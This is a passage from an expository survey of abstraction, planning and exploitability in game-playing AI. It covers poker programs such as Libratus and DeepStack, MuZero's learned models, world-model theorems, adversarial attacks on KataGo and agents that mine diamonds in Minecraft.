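| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Every card distinguished | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |

In the last two columns, local best response chose its actions this way only in the final two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, the average of the two blinds. All four competition programs lost more than four times that much.

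In the 2016 competition, less than 24 mbb per hand separated any two of the top three programs. The contest could not expose weaknesses that no entrant was designed to look for. Of the two finalists that were also tested for exploitability, Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable in the test.

Grouping cards caused much of the losses. When local best response used only bets that were in Hyperborean's small game, the program had nothing to translate, yet both versions still lost about 4,700 to 4,800 mbb. The program that distinguished every card did far better as long as local best response used only bets in that program's small game. But storing its strategy took almost two terabytes, which left room for very few bet sizes. When local best response used other bets, it won 2,403 mbb, and better translation reduced this only to about 1,980.

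These losses are to an opponent who knows the program's exact probabilities, which human players don't. In 2015, a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program that relied on abstraction, by 91 mbb per hand. That margin is large by professional standards but far smaller than the losses in the table. Such a program may be adequate against today's opponents, but folding every hand would give a better guarantee against all possible opponents.

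### When more detail makes play worse

Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) showed in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* that using a finer abstraction, the obvious response to these failures, can make a strategy more exploitable. They used Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. Its deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player receives one private card and bets, then one shared card is revealed and they bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins; otherwise, the higher card wins.

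In a coarse version of the game, a player knows only whether their private card is a king and whether it matches the shared card. Waugh and colleagues could give this limited view to either player or to both. They solved each version and measured the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a bet per hand:

| First player's view | Opponent's view in the small game | Exploitability |
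|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Coarse | 272.2 |
| Full | Coarse | 348.9 |
| Coarse | Full | 69.0 |
| Full | Full | 0 |

Giving the first player full information about the cards, while leaving the opponent's view coarse, raised exploitability from 272.2 to 348.9. Part of the increase arose because the small game has several equilibria and the solver happened to find a poor one, but even the best had an exploitability of 290.3.

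Waugh and colleagues use a still simpler game to explain the effect. One player chooses row A or B, the other chooses a column at the same time, and the table gives the row player's winnings:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, the average result is 8 − 3p against column c and 6p against column d. These are equal at p = 8/9, which guarantees an average of 5.33, the best the row player can do in the full game.

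Suppose a small game lets the row player choose only B and the opponent only c. The solution is B, which guarantees 5 in the full game, so its exploitability is only 0.33. If we add row A to the small game, the solver switches to it, because A wins 8 against c. In the full game, the opponent answers with d and the row player wins nothing, so exploitability rises to 5.33. The extra choice helps the row player take advantage of a weakness that the opponent has only in the small game.

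Giving the opponent more choices in the small game can also make the resulting strategy worse. If the small game has both rows but only columns a and b, every p of at least 5/8 is an equilibrium strategy, including the ideal 8/9. Adding column c leaves p = 6/11 as the only solution. That strategy is adapted to c but wins just 3.27 against d, which the small game omits.

In *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, Kroer and Sandholm note that such pathologies cannot occur with a single agent, which can ignore extra choices, as the robot in the four-room grid could. Bounds on value loss for a single agent also assume that the world's responses are fixed. Kroer and Sandholm point out that earlier bounds for games required a condition that the best practical methods of grouping cards do not meet. Their own analysis drops this condition and accounts for the error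 exactly, but only for a particular strategy already computed.

Refining the player's own view of the game never increases exploitability if the opponent in the small game can distinguish every card and take every action of the full game. The solver is then looking for the strategy with the best worst-case result in the full game, and having more strategies to choose from cannot make that result worse. Against such an opponent in Leduc hold'em, exploitability was 219.3 when the player knew nothing about the private card until the shared card appeared, 69.0 when the player could recognize a king, and 55.2 when the player could tell all three ranks apart.

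Modeling one player in full is usually too expensive in large games, but a later algorithm made it possible for limit hold'em. Bard and colleagues used it to look for pathologies in that game at full size. They divided the cards into 5, 8 or 12 groups per round, separately for each player, and played the resulting strategies against one another. Both measures below are in mbb per hand:

| Player's groups | Opponent's groups in the small game | Exploitability | Average winnings against the others |
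|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 317 | −16 |
| 12 | 12 | 289 | 16 |
| 5 | 12 | 234 | −20 |
| 12 | 5 | 436 | 19 |
| 12 | No grouping | 87 | −12 |

The pathologies do occur in the full-size game. A player with 5 groups who prepared for an opponent with 12 was less exploitable than one who used 12 for both players. But when both players had the same number of groups, more groups meant lower exploitability and higher winnings, so refinement usually helped in the way most programmers applied it.

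The table also shows that the strategy with the highest winnings was the most exploitable. The least exploitable strategy lost on average, and even lost slightly to the strategy with only 5 groups for each player. Protection against attacks that none of these opponents made reduced its winnings. Which strategy counts as "near-optimal" can therefore depend on which opponents the player expects.

### Solving the rest of the hand again

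Two 2017 programs, DeepStack and Libratus, reduced the errors caused by abstraction by doing more of the computation during play. Once a hand reaches a particular situation, most of the game's 10¹⁶⁰ decision points can no longer occur, so the program can solve the rest in much finer detail.

Chess programs had long searched ahead from the current position, but a poker program cannot solve the rest of the game in isolation. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain why with a coin game. One player, here called Ann, sees how the coin landed, and the other, Bob, does not. Ann can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 on heads and costs her $0.50 on tails. If she plays instead, Bob guesses how the coin landed. She pays him $1 if he is right and receives $1 if he is wrong.

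If Bob guesses heads with probability q, playing is worth 1 − 2q to Ann when the coin is heads and 2q − 1 when it is tails. Bob wants to make sure she never gains by playing instead of selling, so he needs 1 − 2q to be at most 0.5 and 2q − 1 to be at most −0.5. Only q = ¼ satisfies both. If the sale prices were reversed, he would need q = ¾, even though the guessing itself would be the same. Unlike a lemma, which stays true however mathematicians prove the rest of the theorem, the right way to guess depends on what Ann could have earned by selling.

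A player who assumes that the opponent has followed the small game's strategy up to this point can be exploited. If that strategy has Ann play three quarters of her heads coins and half of her tails coins, 60% of the coins she plays would be heads, so Bob would always guess heads. Ann can then sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, for an average of $0.75. Correct play by Bob would have held her average to zero.

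A safer method solves the remaining game as if the opponent could first choose to leave with the amount they could have won against the original strategy. The new strategy must make continuing no more attractive than leaving, so it cannot be more exploitable than the original.

Brown and Sandholm usually got better results by setting these amounts to estimates of what each player would win under perfect play, though this gives up the strict guarantee. A coarse abstraction can produce good estimates even when its strategy is poor. In one reduced form of hold'em, they built an abstraction 0.02% the size of the game. A worst-case opponent could win 112 mbb per hand against its strategy for the first player, whereas perfect play would have limited the loss to about 37. The abstraction's estimate of the loss under perfect play was 35. The agent in the landmark task similarly used values from its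 coarse plan to decide where to cut corners.

Brown and Sandholm measured the gain by removing one of three bet sizes from a program's small game and letting its opponent use all three. The program's exploitability was 1,465 mbb per hand with translation and 119 when it re-solved the rest of the hand after each unfamiliar bet. Re-solving also repaired errors from grouping cards. In one test with 30,000 groups, it reduced exploitability from 41 to 9 mbb, while the shortcut of trusting the opponent's past play raised it to 397. The shortcut did well in most of their other tests, so it is hard to know in advance when it will fail.

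### Libratus and DeepStack against professionals

Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm, used a precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds. According to *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), this was because Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation that early. From the third round on, it computed a new solution without grouping cards, and did so again after every bet by its opponent. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four leading specialists in the two-player game and won by 147 mbb per hand.

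DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calculates its strategy again at every decision. To keep the calculation manageable, it looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round, where a neural network estimates how much each possible pair of private cards is worth. In the last two rounds, it calculates to the end of the hand. The researchers trained one network on ten million randomly generated situations, which took 175 years of processor time to solve, and used it to help train another for earlier in the hand. During play, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes. This leaves about ten million decision points, which one graphics card can handle in under five seconds.

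Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's error is at most ε and the solver runs for T rounds, exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The theorem covers a version that considers every possible bet, not the program that actually played, so the evidence for that program comes from tests.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won an average of 492 mbb per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players completed the 3,000 hands asked of them, and DeepStack beat ten of these players by a statistically significant margin. Its average win was much larger than Libratus's, but Libratus faced top specialists in long matches, so the larger win doesn't show that DeepStack was the stronger program.

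Local best response lost to DeepStack by more than 350 mbb per hand in every setting, including those with 56 bet sizes. Earlier programs had lost 3,000 or more to it, so this is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is close to zero. Local best response had also lost 536 mbb per hand to the program that distinguished every card, in a game limited to that program's own bets, although a worst-case opponent could have won 90. Moravčík and colleagues likewise conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. DeepStack's learned estimates are one place to look, since attackers later found serious errors in the learned estimates of Go programs. Brown and Sandholm's main measurements of exploitability come from smaller games, so they don't show how exploitable Libratus was.

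Both programs still use abstraction. DeepStack's networks sort cards into 1,000 groups, and its calculations leave out most bets. But each calculation starts from its actual cards and the actual pot, so the simplifications affect only its estimates of later play, and DeepStack calculates again when it reaches that point. A program that translates bets, by contrast, can carry a wrong pot size through the rest of the hand.

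People supplied the list of bets, the measures of card strength and the overall design, while computers formed the groups and learned the values. This preparation remains useful over an unlimited number of hands because the rules never change.

### Poker programs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on how best to group cards. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *KrwEmd*, point out that the usual methods, including those in DeepStack and Libratus, consider only a hand's present and future prospects and ignore how it developed. Two hands can have the same chances now even though one was strong from the start and the other improved late. The new method takes this history into account, and in a smaller form of hold'em it produced stronger play than existing methods with the same number of groups.

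Other researchers have trained neural networks to play without any explicit grouping. Fu and colleagues report that these programs have made progress but have not surpassed Libratus. One reason they give is that it is hard to learn how to describe the cards and how to play them at the same time, when the only feedback is the result of each hand.

An equilibrium strategy also wins less than it could against weak players, because it does not adapt to their mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that learns an opponent's mistakes from earlier hands. Its tests use Leduc hold'em and the even smaller Kuhn poker, where researchers can compare its play with an exact equilibrium. In full-size poker, according to Pinheiro (2026) in *Poker AI*, the practical question is now whether people can be sure that their opponents are human, rather than whether programs can beat people.

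## Go programs: planning with learned models, and how they lose

Poker programs such as Libratus planned with bet sizes and measures of card strength that people had chosen. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own simplified version of each game it played, including Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and nobody has worked out perfect play on a full-sized board, so researchers can measure a program's results against particular opponents but not its value loss.

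### Searching without a board

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, knew the rules of Go, so it could work out exactly what the board would look like after any move. MuZero had to plan without them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three functions that it learned instead:

- The representation function turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
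- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each action, and a value, which in Go estimates who will win.

MuZero plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. In board games, it runs 800 simulations for each move. A simulation starts from the hidden state for the current position and follows promising actions through states that the search has already examined. It then adds one new state and estimates its value. At each state along the way, it takes the action with the highest

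Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average value found so far after that action, P is the probability that the policy gives it, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c is about 1.25. After 100 visits, an untried action with P = 0.5 gets a bonus of 6.25, while one with P = 0.001 gets 0.0125. Since a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the search will soon try the likely action but may never try the unlikely one. MuZero then chooses its real move according to how often the search visited each option.

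The program learned by playing against itself. The training procedure ran the model for five steps along the moves played in a stretch of one of these games. It then corrected the predicted rewards toward the real ones, the values toward the final result, and the policy toward the moves that the search had preferred. The hidden state did not have to match the board or contain enough information to redraw it, so the program could drop any detail that did not help with these three predictions. Learning this abstraction took a million training steps, each on 2,048 stretches of play.

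In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength. It also matched AlphaZero when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, although MuZero's searches during training had lasted only about a tenth of a second. Replacing the exact rules with a learned model therefore did not visibly weaken play in these games. MuZero also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari video games. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

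### When a model is good enough

MuZero's model can be wrong about the world and still lead to good decisions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a value to each state, the Bellman update is

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ],

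the reward expected now plus the discounted value expected one step later. A model has its own rewards and probabilities, which produce their own update. Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, the model is value equivalent to the environment if its update equals the true one for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and that A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and a third room, C, is worth 5. The action's expected value is then 5. A model in which the action always leads to C is wrong about where the agent will go, but it gives the right value. If the rewards then change so that C is worth 10 and the other rooms 0, the same model predicts 10, but the agent gets 0. Only the true probabilities give the right answer for both sets of values, because the two values and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1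 give three independent equations for three unknowns.

Grimm and colleagues generalized this calculation. In a world with S states and A actions, if a model is value-equivalent for m linearly independent policies and k linearly independent value functions, its transition probabilities have at most S(SA − mk) free dimensions. With 100 states and four actions, an unrestricted model has 39,600 free dimensions. If the policies cover all four actions, ten value functions leave at most 36,000, fifty leave at most 20,000, and a hundred leave none, so only the true environment qualifies.

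An agent with one goal may need far fewer value functions than that. Grimm and colleagues limited the complexity of the learned models in tests on the four-room grid, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. Models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the limit was strict. Predicting every transition uses a small model's capacity on details that may never affect the reward.

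*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) loosens the standard by requiring only that the model give the right long-run value for each policy. A model that does this for every deterministic policy is good enough for optimal planning, even though it may leave a lot out. Suppose one door leads to a wing of a building with no rewards and no way back. A model can get the layout of that wing wrong and still give every policy the right value. But once someone puts a reward in the wing, the layout matters. A model that gives the right values for every policy under every possible reward has to contain the true transition probabilities. So an agent can leave much more out of its model when it has one goal than when it may have to pursue any goal.

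### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Training toward value equivalence does not guarantee it, even for one goal. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

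Predictions for the next step or two were almost perfect. The errors grew with each step after that, even within the five or ten steps that the agents had trained on and even when the agent followed its own policy. They were larger for series of actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search can't reliably choose a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

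He and colleagues then tested how much MuZero's planning depends on its policy. They gave every action the same P in the search formula, so the search could explore freely, and estimated values by random play inside the model. This free search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the learned policy, planning did better than the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than with a perfect model. Evidently the policy not only saves time but also keeps the search among familiar actions, whose results the model can predict.

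These tasks are much simpler than Go, and the researchers had removed MuZero's learned value estimates from the search, so the results don't show that its Go model was poor. But the evidence for that model comes from games against AlphaZero, which also learned by playing itself. Both programs would tend to avoid the kinds of positions that they both rated as bad, so those games provide little evidence of how accurate the model was there.

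### What an agent must know to achieve many goals

Value equivalence concerns models that an agent uses for planning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals has learned an accurate model of its world, even if it was only trained to choose good actions directly, because anyone could reconstruct such a model from its choices.

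They assume a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the state fully and does not act at random. Someone can give it any goal made up of as many as n steps, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", including a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. An observer can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

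√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We tell the robot to press a left or right button and then push the door 100 times. It succeeds if it pressed left and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed right and the door opens more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot presses right when k is small and switches to left at around k = 30. We can therefore work out the 30% by varying k and seeing which button the robot presses, without examining its memory or watching the door.

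For P = 0.3 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.065 if n = 101 and 0.0065 if n = 10,001. For the same P, an agent that achieves every goal of up to 10,001 steps only 1% as often as the best possible agent must still be accurate to within 0.065. For rare events, the bound is looser relative to P. If P = 0.001 and n = 101, a perfect agent's error can be 0.0045, more than four times P. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible, which would be a serious omission if the event were, say, a fire.

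The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal short-sighted agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For instance, an agent choosing between two doors only needs to know which is more likely to open, so it chooses the same door whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

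Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents trained in a random world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and their average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They see no guarantee that an agent will generalize to long tasks in domains where nobody can learn such a model.

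The theorem takes the list of states as given, so it supports Simon's doubt less than it appears to. An agent that could pursue any goal in a complex world would need a model as detailed as that world, but an agent with narrower goals needs to keep only the distinctions those goals depend on. If the states are rooms and every goal is to reach some room, an accurate model of the connections between rooms is enough, and the agent can ignore the furniture. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, but not that the agent plans with it.

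### How far the theorem reaches

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the theorem's goals are unnatural. They instead calculate how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about the world. With n states and m actions, they find that it reveals exactly n log₂ m bits. For 100 states and four actions, this is 200 bits, whereas a full description of the world needs 39,600 independent probabilities.

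There are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign one of four actions to each of 100 states. If every possible world is equally likely at the start, each assignment is optimal in an equal share of them, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns a world where one is best there into a world where the other is. Learning which assignment is optimal therefore divides the number of possible worlds by 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰. This factor is the same for any reward that differs between at least two states. A policy that is only nearly optimal may reveal less, so the result supports the idea that an agent with one goal can do without most of the information about the world.

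Most useful agents have several goals but not every conceivable one. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, prove a version of the theorem for this case in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). An agent that is competent across a range of tasks must have an accurate model of the actions that are useful in those tasks, but it doesn't need to model everything else accurately. Suppose a task has one six-step solution. With 40 possible actions at each step, random search needs about 4.1 billion tries on average. If it tries only the eight relevant actions, it needs about 262,000.

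If the eight leave out an action that the solution requires, the search will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues guard against this by giving the remaining actions a small probability, which the search adjusts as it goes. They prove that, for a solution of L steps, this needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many tries as the best fixed probability, or about 41 times as many for six steps. They also had a language model predict the results of moving three blocks on a table. The search found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average when it considered only the actions that the language model judged possible, but found none within its limit of four simulations when it considered every action. They ran each test only four times. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, mistakes about which actions were possible were enough to make planning fail badly.

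*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the theorem's assumptions about the agent, requiring it to do well only on average across the goals and allowing it to act partly at random. As goals get longer, the error bound then levels off at about the agent's average shortfall instead of shrinking to zero. An agent with an average shortfall of 5% could have an average error of around 0.05 in its model, however long its goals. If the agent sees only part of the world, its choices may not reveal the transition probabilities at all, but it must still remember enough to tell apart past events that call for different bets. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

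*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that may see nothing of the world. The extension works because the goals have no deadline. After placing its bet, a blind agent can move at random until it has pushed the door enough times, so only the bet requires knowledge. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, as it does in most real tasks. A blind agent whose goals concerned only its own observations would also not need to know the underlying world.

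### An opponent that looks for blind spots

Ordinary Go has a single goal, so by these arguments a program can ignore a lot of detail and still play well. But the opponent can choose which positions the program has to judge. KataGo, a free program in wide use since 2019, plays far better than any human. It follows AlphaZero's design and has the rules built in, so its search always computes board positions correctly. It simplifies the search by stopping each line of play long before the end of the game and relying on a neural network's estimate of who will win.

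In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, by luring it into blunders rather than by playing Go well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several of the best Go programs.

A player captures a connected group of stones, removing it from the board, by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a group that forms a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, although a human player can see the danger. The network's learned summary of the board is excellent for almost every position but omits or misjudges what decides this one.

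KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. The amount of search is in visits, which count the simulations that KataGo runs before each move:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training against the attack | Superhuman settings | Over 97% |
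| December 2023, with such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | 56% |

Each row of the table has a different attacker, so comparing rows doesn't separate the effects of training and search. Wang and colleagues report that their attacker could still beat KataGo when KataGo used ten million visits per move. More search is a poor remedy because, as in the Tower of Hanoi, the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a search examined three moves at every turn, ten million visits would cover every line only fourteen moves deep, and the attacker may need many more moves than that to surround the ring. KataGo searches deeper along lines to which its policy assigns high probability, but it can miss a threat with low probability under that policy.

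Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on constructed examples of the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each trained against the other, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defense. Most of the new attackers still used rings, with different shapes of stones inside. These shapes make little difference to correct play, and people handle them easily. Defensive training made the attack harder but did not teach the program a general rule for judging rings. At 65,536 visits, one defended version still lost 56% of its games to an attacker far weaker than KataGo in ordinary play, though this was better than losing nearly all of them.

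### Positions that almost never arise

A defender of KataGo can reply that a Go program should be good at Go as people play it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the ring before them, despite years of heavy use. If such a position arose in one ordinary game in 100,000 and KataGo always lost from it, its win rate would fall by only 0.001 percentage points. The mistake hardly matters when people use KataGo to review their own games, or when it plays an opponent who doesn't know the trick.

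That estimate depends on who is playing. If an opponent aims for the position, it can arise in most games, and the program goes from losing almost no games this way to losing more than half. Once an attack is public, how often the position arose in the past is a poor guide to how often it will arise in the future, especially if a person can learn the attack. Poker programs had the same weakness when they played one another in competitions where no entrant had designed a program to disrupt the competition.

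The position's rarity also helps explain why the mistake lasted. KataGo learned mostly from games against itself, and if neither side builds and surrounds such rings, the training never corrects the network's judgment of them. He and colleagues found the same pattern in MuZero's models, which were least accurate about actions the agent seldom took. Self-play makes a program accurate in the positions it tends to reach, but we can't judge from its results there how it will do elsewhere.

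The reply is stronger in tasks without an opponent, where nobody deliberately steers the agent toward its mistakes. The agent's own planning may still do so by accident, because a search for the highest predicted value tends to pick actions that the model overrates, and a freer search can find more of them. This may be part of the reason MuZero's free search failed with the spacecraft and in Breakout. Keeping the search close to familiar actions reduces the danger, but it also makes the agent less likely to discover a much better plan.

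## Minecraft: subgoals given by designers and subgoals learned

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up one-meter blocks, stack them and turn them into tools. It has monsters, but no opponent that searches for the agent's blind spots, as KataGo's attackers did. The game is difficult because an agent may act for many minutes before the result shows whether it was on the right track. Subgoals shorten that wait. Designers supply them in some systems, a language model supplies them in others, and a few agents learn their own.

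### Twelve items and 24,000 actions

Since 2019, researchers have tested agents in Minecraft mainly on obtaining a diamond, starting with nothing. The usual chain has twelve items. The player cuts a log, turns it into planks, and uses these to make sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. With that pickaxe, the player digs cobblestone for a stone pickaxe and a furnace. Mining iron ore requires the stone pickaxe. The player then smelts the ore into ingots in the furnace and uses them to make the iron pickaxe needed to mine a diamond.

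Experienced Minecraft players take about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond, according to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025). The game generates a new world for each attempt. Crafting works the same way in every world, but diamonds are rare, deep underground and in different places, so an agent cannot memorize a route to them.

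### Rewards for milestones

DreamerV3 learned the task from scratch, without recordings of human play. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes its three neural networks: a world model that compresses what the agent sees and predicts what will happen next, an actor that chooses actions, and a critic that estimates future reward. The actor practices on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, less than a second of play, and no part of the program sets subgoals.

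The designers put the subgoals into the reward. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the 2025 *Nature* version of the DreamerV3 paper, the agent earns one point the first time it obtains each of the twelve items in an episode. DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, so a one-point reward for a diamond 24,000 steps away would be worth 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³², at the start of the episode. If the twelve items were evenly spaced over those steps, the next one would never be more than 2,000 steps away. A reward at that distance is worth about 0.0025, which is still small but gives a learning algorithm some chance of learning from it.

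The designers also simplified the controls. The agent chooses among 25 actions, some of which craft a whole item at once, and blocks break within a few steps. In the normal game, a player has to hold down the mouse button to break a block. An untrained agent choosing among 25 actions at random would pick the block-breaking action 400 times in a row with a probability of 25⁻⁴⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁵⁵⁹. Faster breaking has much the same effect as giving the agent an option that holds the button down.

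All ten DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while three other well-known learning algorithms found none. But Hafner and colleagues report that by the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, or about one in 250. Each episode lasted 30 minutes or until the agent died.

### A list of 25 instructions

Dreamer 4, the 2025 successor, did not play the actual game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, first by predicting the video and then by practicing in its own predictions of the game. It receives the same images as a human player and uses the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

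Its subgoals come from a fixed list of 25 instructions, such as "mine log" and "craft stone pickaxe", each with a count. The list starts with ten logs, more than the first tools need, which leaves wood for two more crafting tables later. An agent that gathered only enough wood for each subgoal might have to climb out of the mine to find a tree.

Hafner and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the agent, which makes it possible to see how much the subgoals contributed. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 one-hour episodes in which each version obtained an item:

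| Version, all using the learned world model | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players, no subgoals | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Imitates recorded players, told the current subgoal | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Also practices inside the world model (Dreamer 4) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

With subgoals, the agent went from almost never making an iron pickaxe to making one in a sixth of its episodes. Practice then nearly doubled that rate and led to seven diamonds, the only ones the agent obtained.

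The list helps least at the end, because its last instruction, to mine diamonds, does not specify where to dig. The agent got a diamond in only about one in 40 of the episodes in which it got an iron pickaxe. It can look back over just 9.6 seconds of play, so it probably cannot remember which tunnels it has searched. Hafner and colleagues leave longer memory and the automatic discovery of subgoals to future work.

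### Language models and tools that see through rock

A language model has learned from its training text that mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so it can write the list of subgoals itself. Voyager, an agent from 2023, did this by writing short programs that called ready-made commands. One command explores until it finds a given resource, and another mines a given material within 32 meters.

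Commands like these may use information that the agent doesn't have. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EviCraft* that when an agent calls a command to mine diamond ore, the code typically searches all the blocks the game has loaded, including those inside solid rock, and walks to the nearest match, so the agent appears to have found a diamond that it never looked for.

Yi and colleagues measured the effect by running the same agents in the same worlds with two sets of tools. One set could use any loaded block, while the other could use only blocks that the agent had touched or that had been in its line of sight. Each language model played 50 one-hour games under each condition. Three mid-sized models obtained a diamond in 76–94% of games with the unrestricted tools, but in only 32–40% with the restricted ones. The strongest model they tested, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 72% with the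 restricted tools.

They then gave one of the mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, each stage of the game separately, with everything it needed from earlier stages. With restricted tools, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts at stages that required no search for a hidden target, and in 41 of 150 at stages that did, such as finding iron or diamonds. With all-seeing tools, it succeeded in 149 and 125. The chain of subgoals, which made the task famous, is now the easy part for these agents. They know what they need next but often can't find it in time, even though their skill library lists the depth of each ore and includes a recommended pattern of tunnels.

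Doubling the length of the game raised the same model's diamond rate only from 32% to 46%, whereas letting it see through rock, with no other change, raised the rate to 86%.

These restricted agents have advantages over the two Dreamers. They recognize every visible block perfectly, see in all directions at once, and have no time limit on computation because the game pauses while they compute. Progress is slower among agents with lower-level controls. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes Mirror, which crafted an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes after about 10 million steps of experience, compared with 1.7% for DreamerV3, and did so without DreamerV3's milestone rewards or simplified controls. Neither obtained a diamond at that stage, but Mirror was tested on only 128 episodes, and an agent that finds a diamond in 0.7% of episodes would have a 41% chance of finding none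 in that many.

The most ambitious result of 2026 came in October, when Faldor, Singh and Raileanu published *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. Beating the game usually means killing a dragon in its final region, the End, which takes many more steps than getting a diamond. Yi and colleagues cite this work when warning that tools may still use information about blocks the agent has never seen, so the win may be partly due to the tools.

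### A manager that sets its own goals

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, an agent that picks its own subgoals rather than taking them from a list supplied by a designer or a language model. It has two networks that learn at the same time. The manager picks a goal every eight steps, and the worker chooses the individual actions.

Each goal is a list of 1,024 numbers representing a state of the agent's learned world model. Choosing that many numbers well would be very hard, so another network compresses each state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. The manager therefore chooses among 8⁸, or about 17 million, goals. It receives the task reward plus a bonus for reaching states that the compression network reconstructs badly, which are usually unfamiliar. The worker receives reward only for getting close to the current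 goal.

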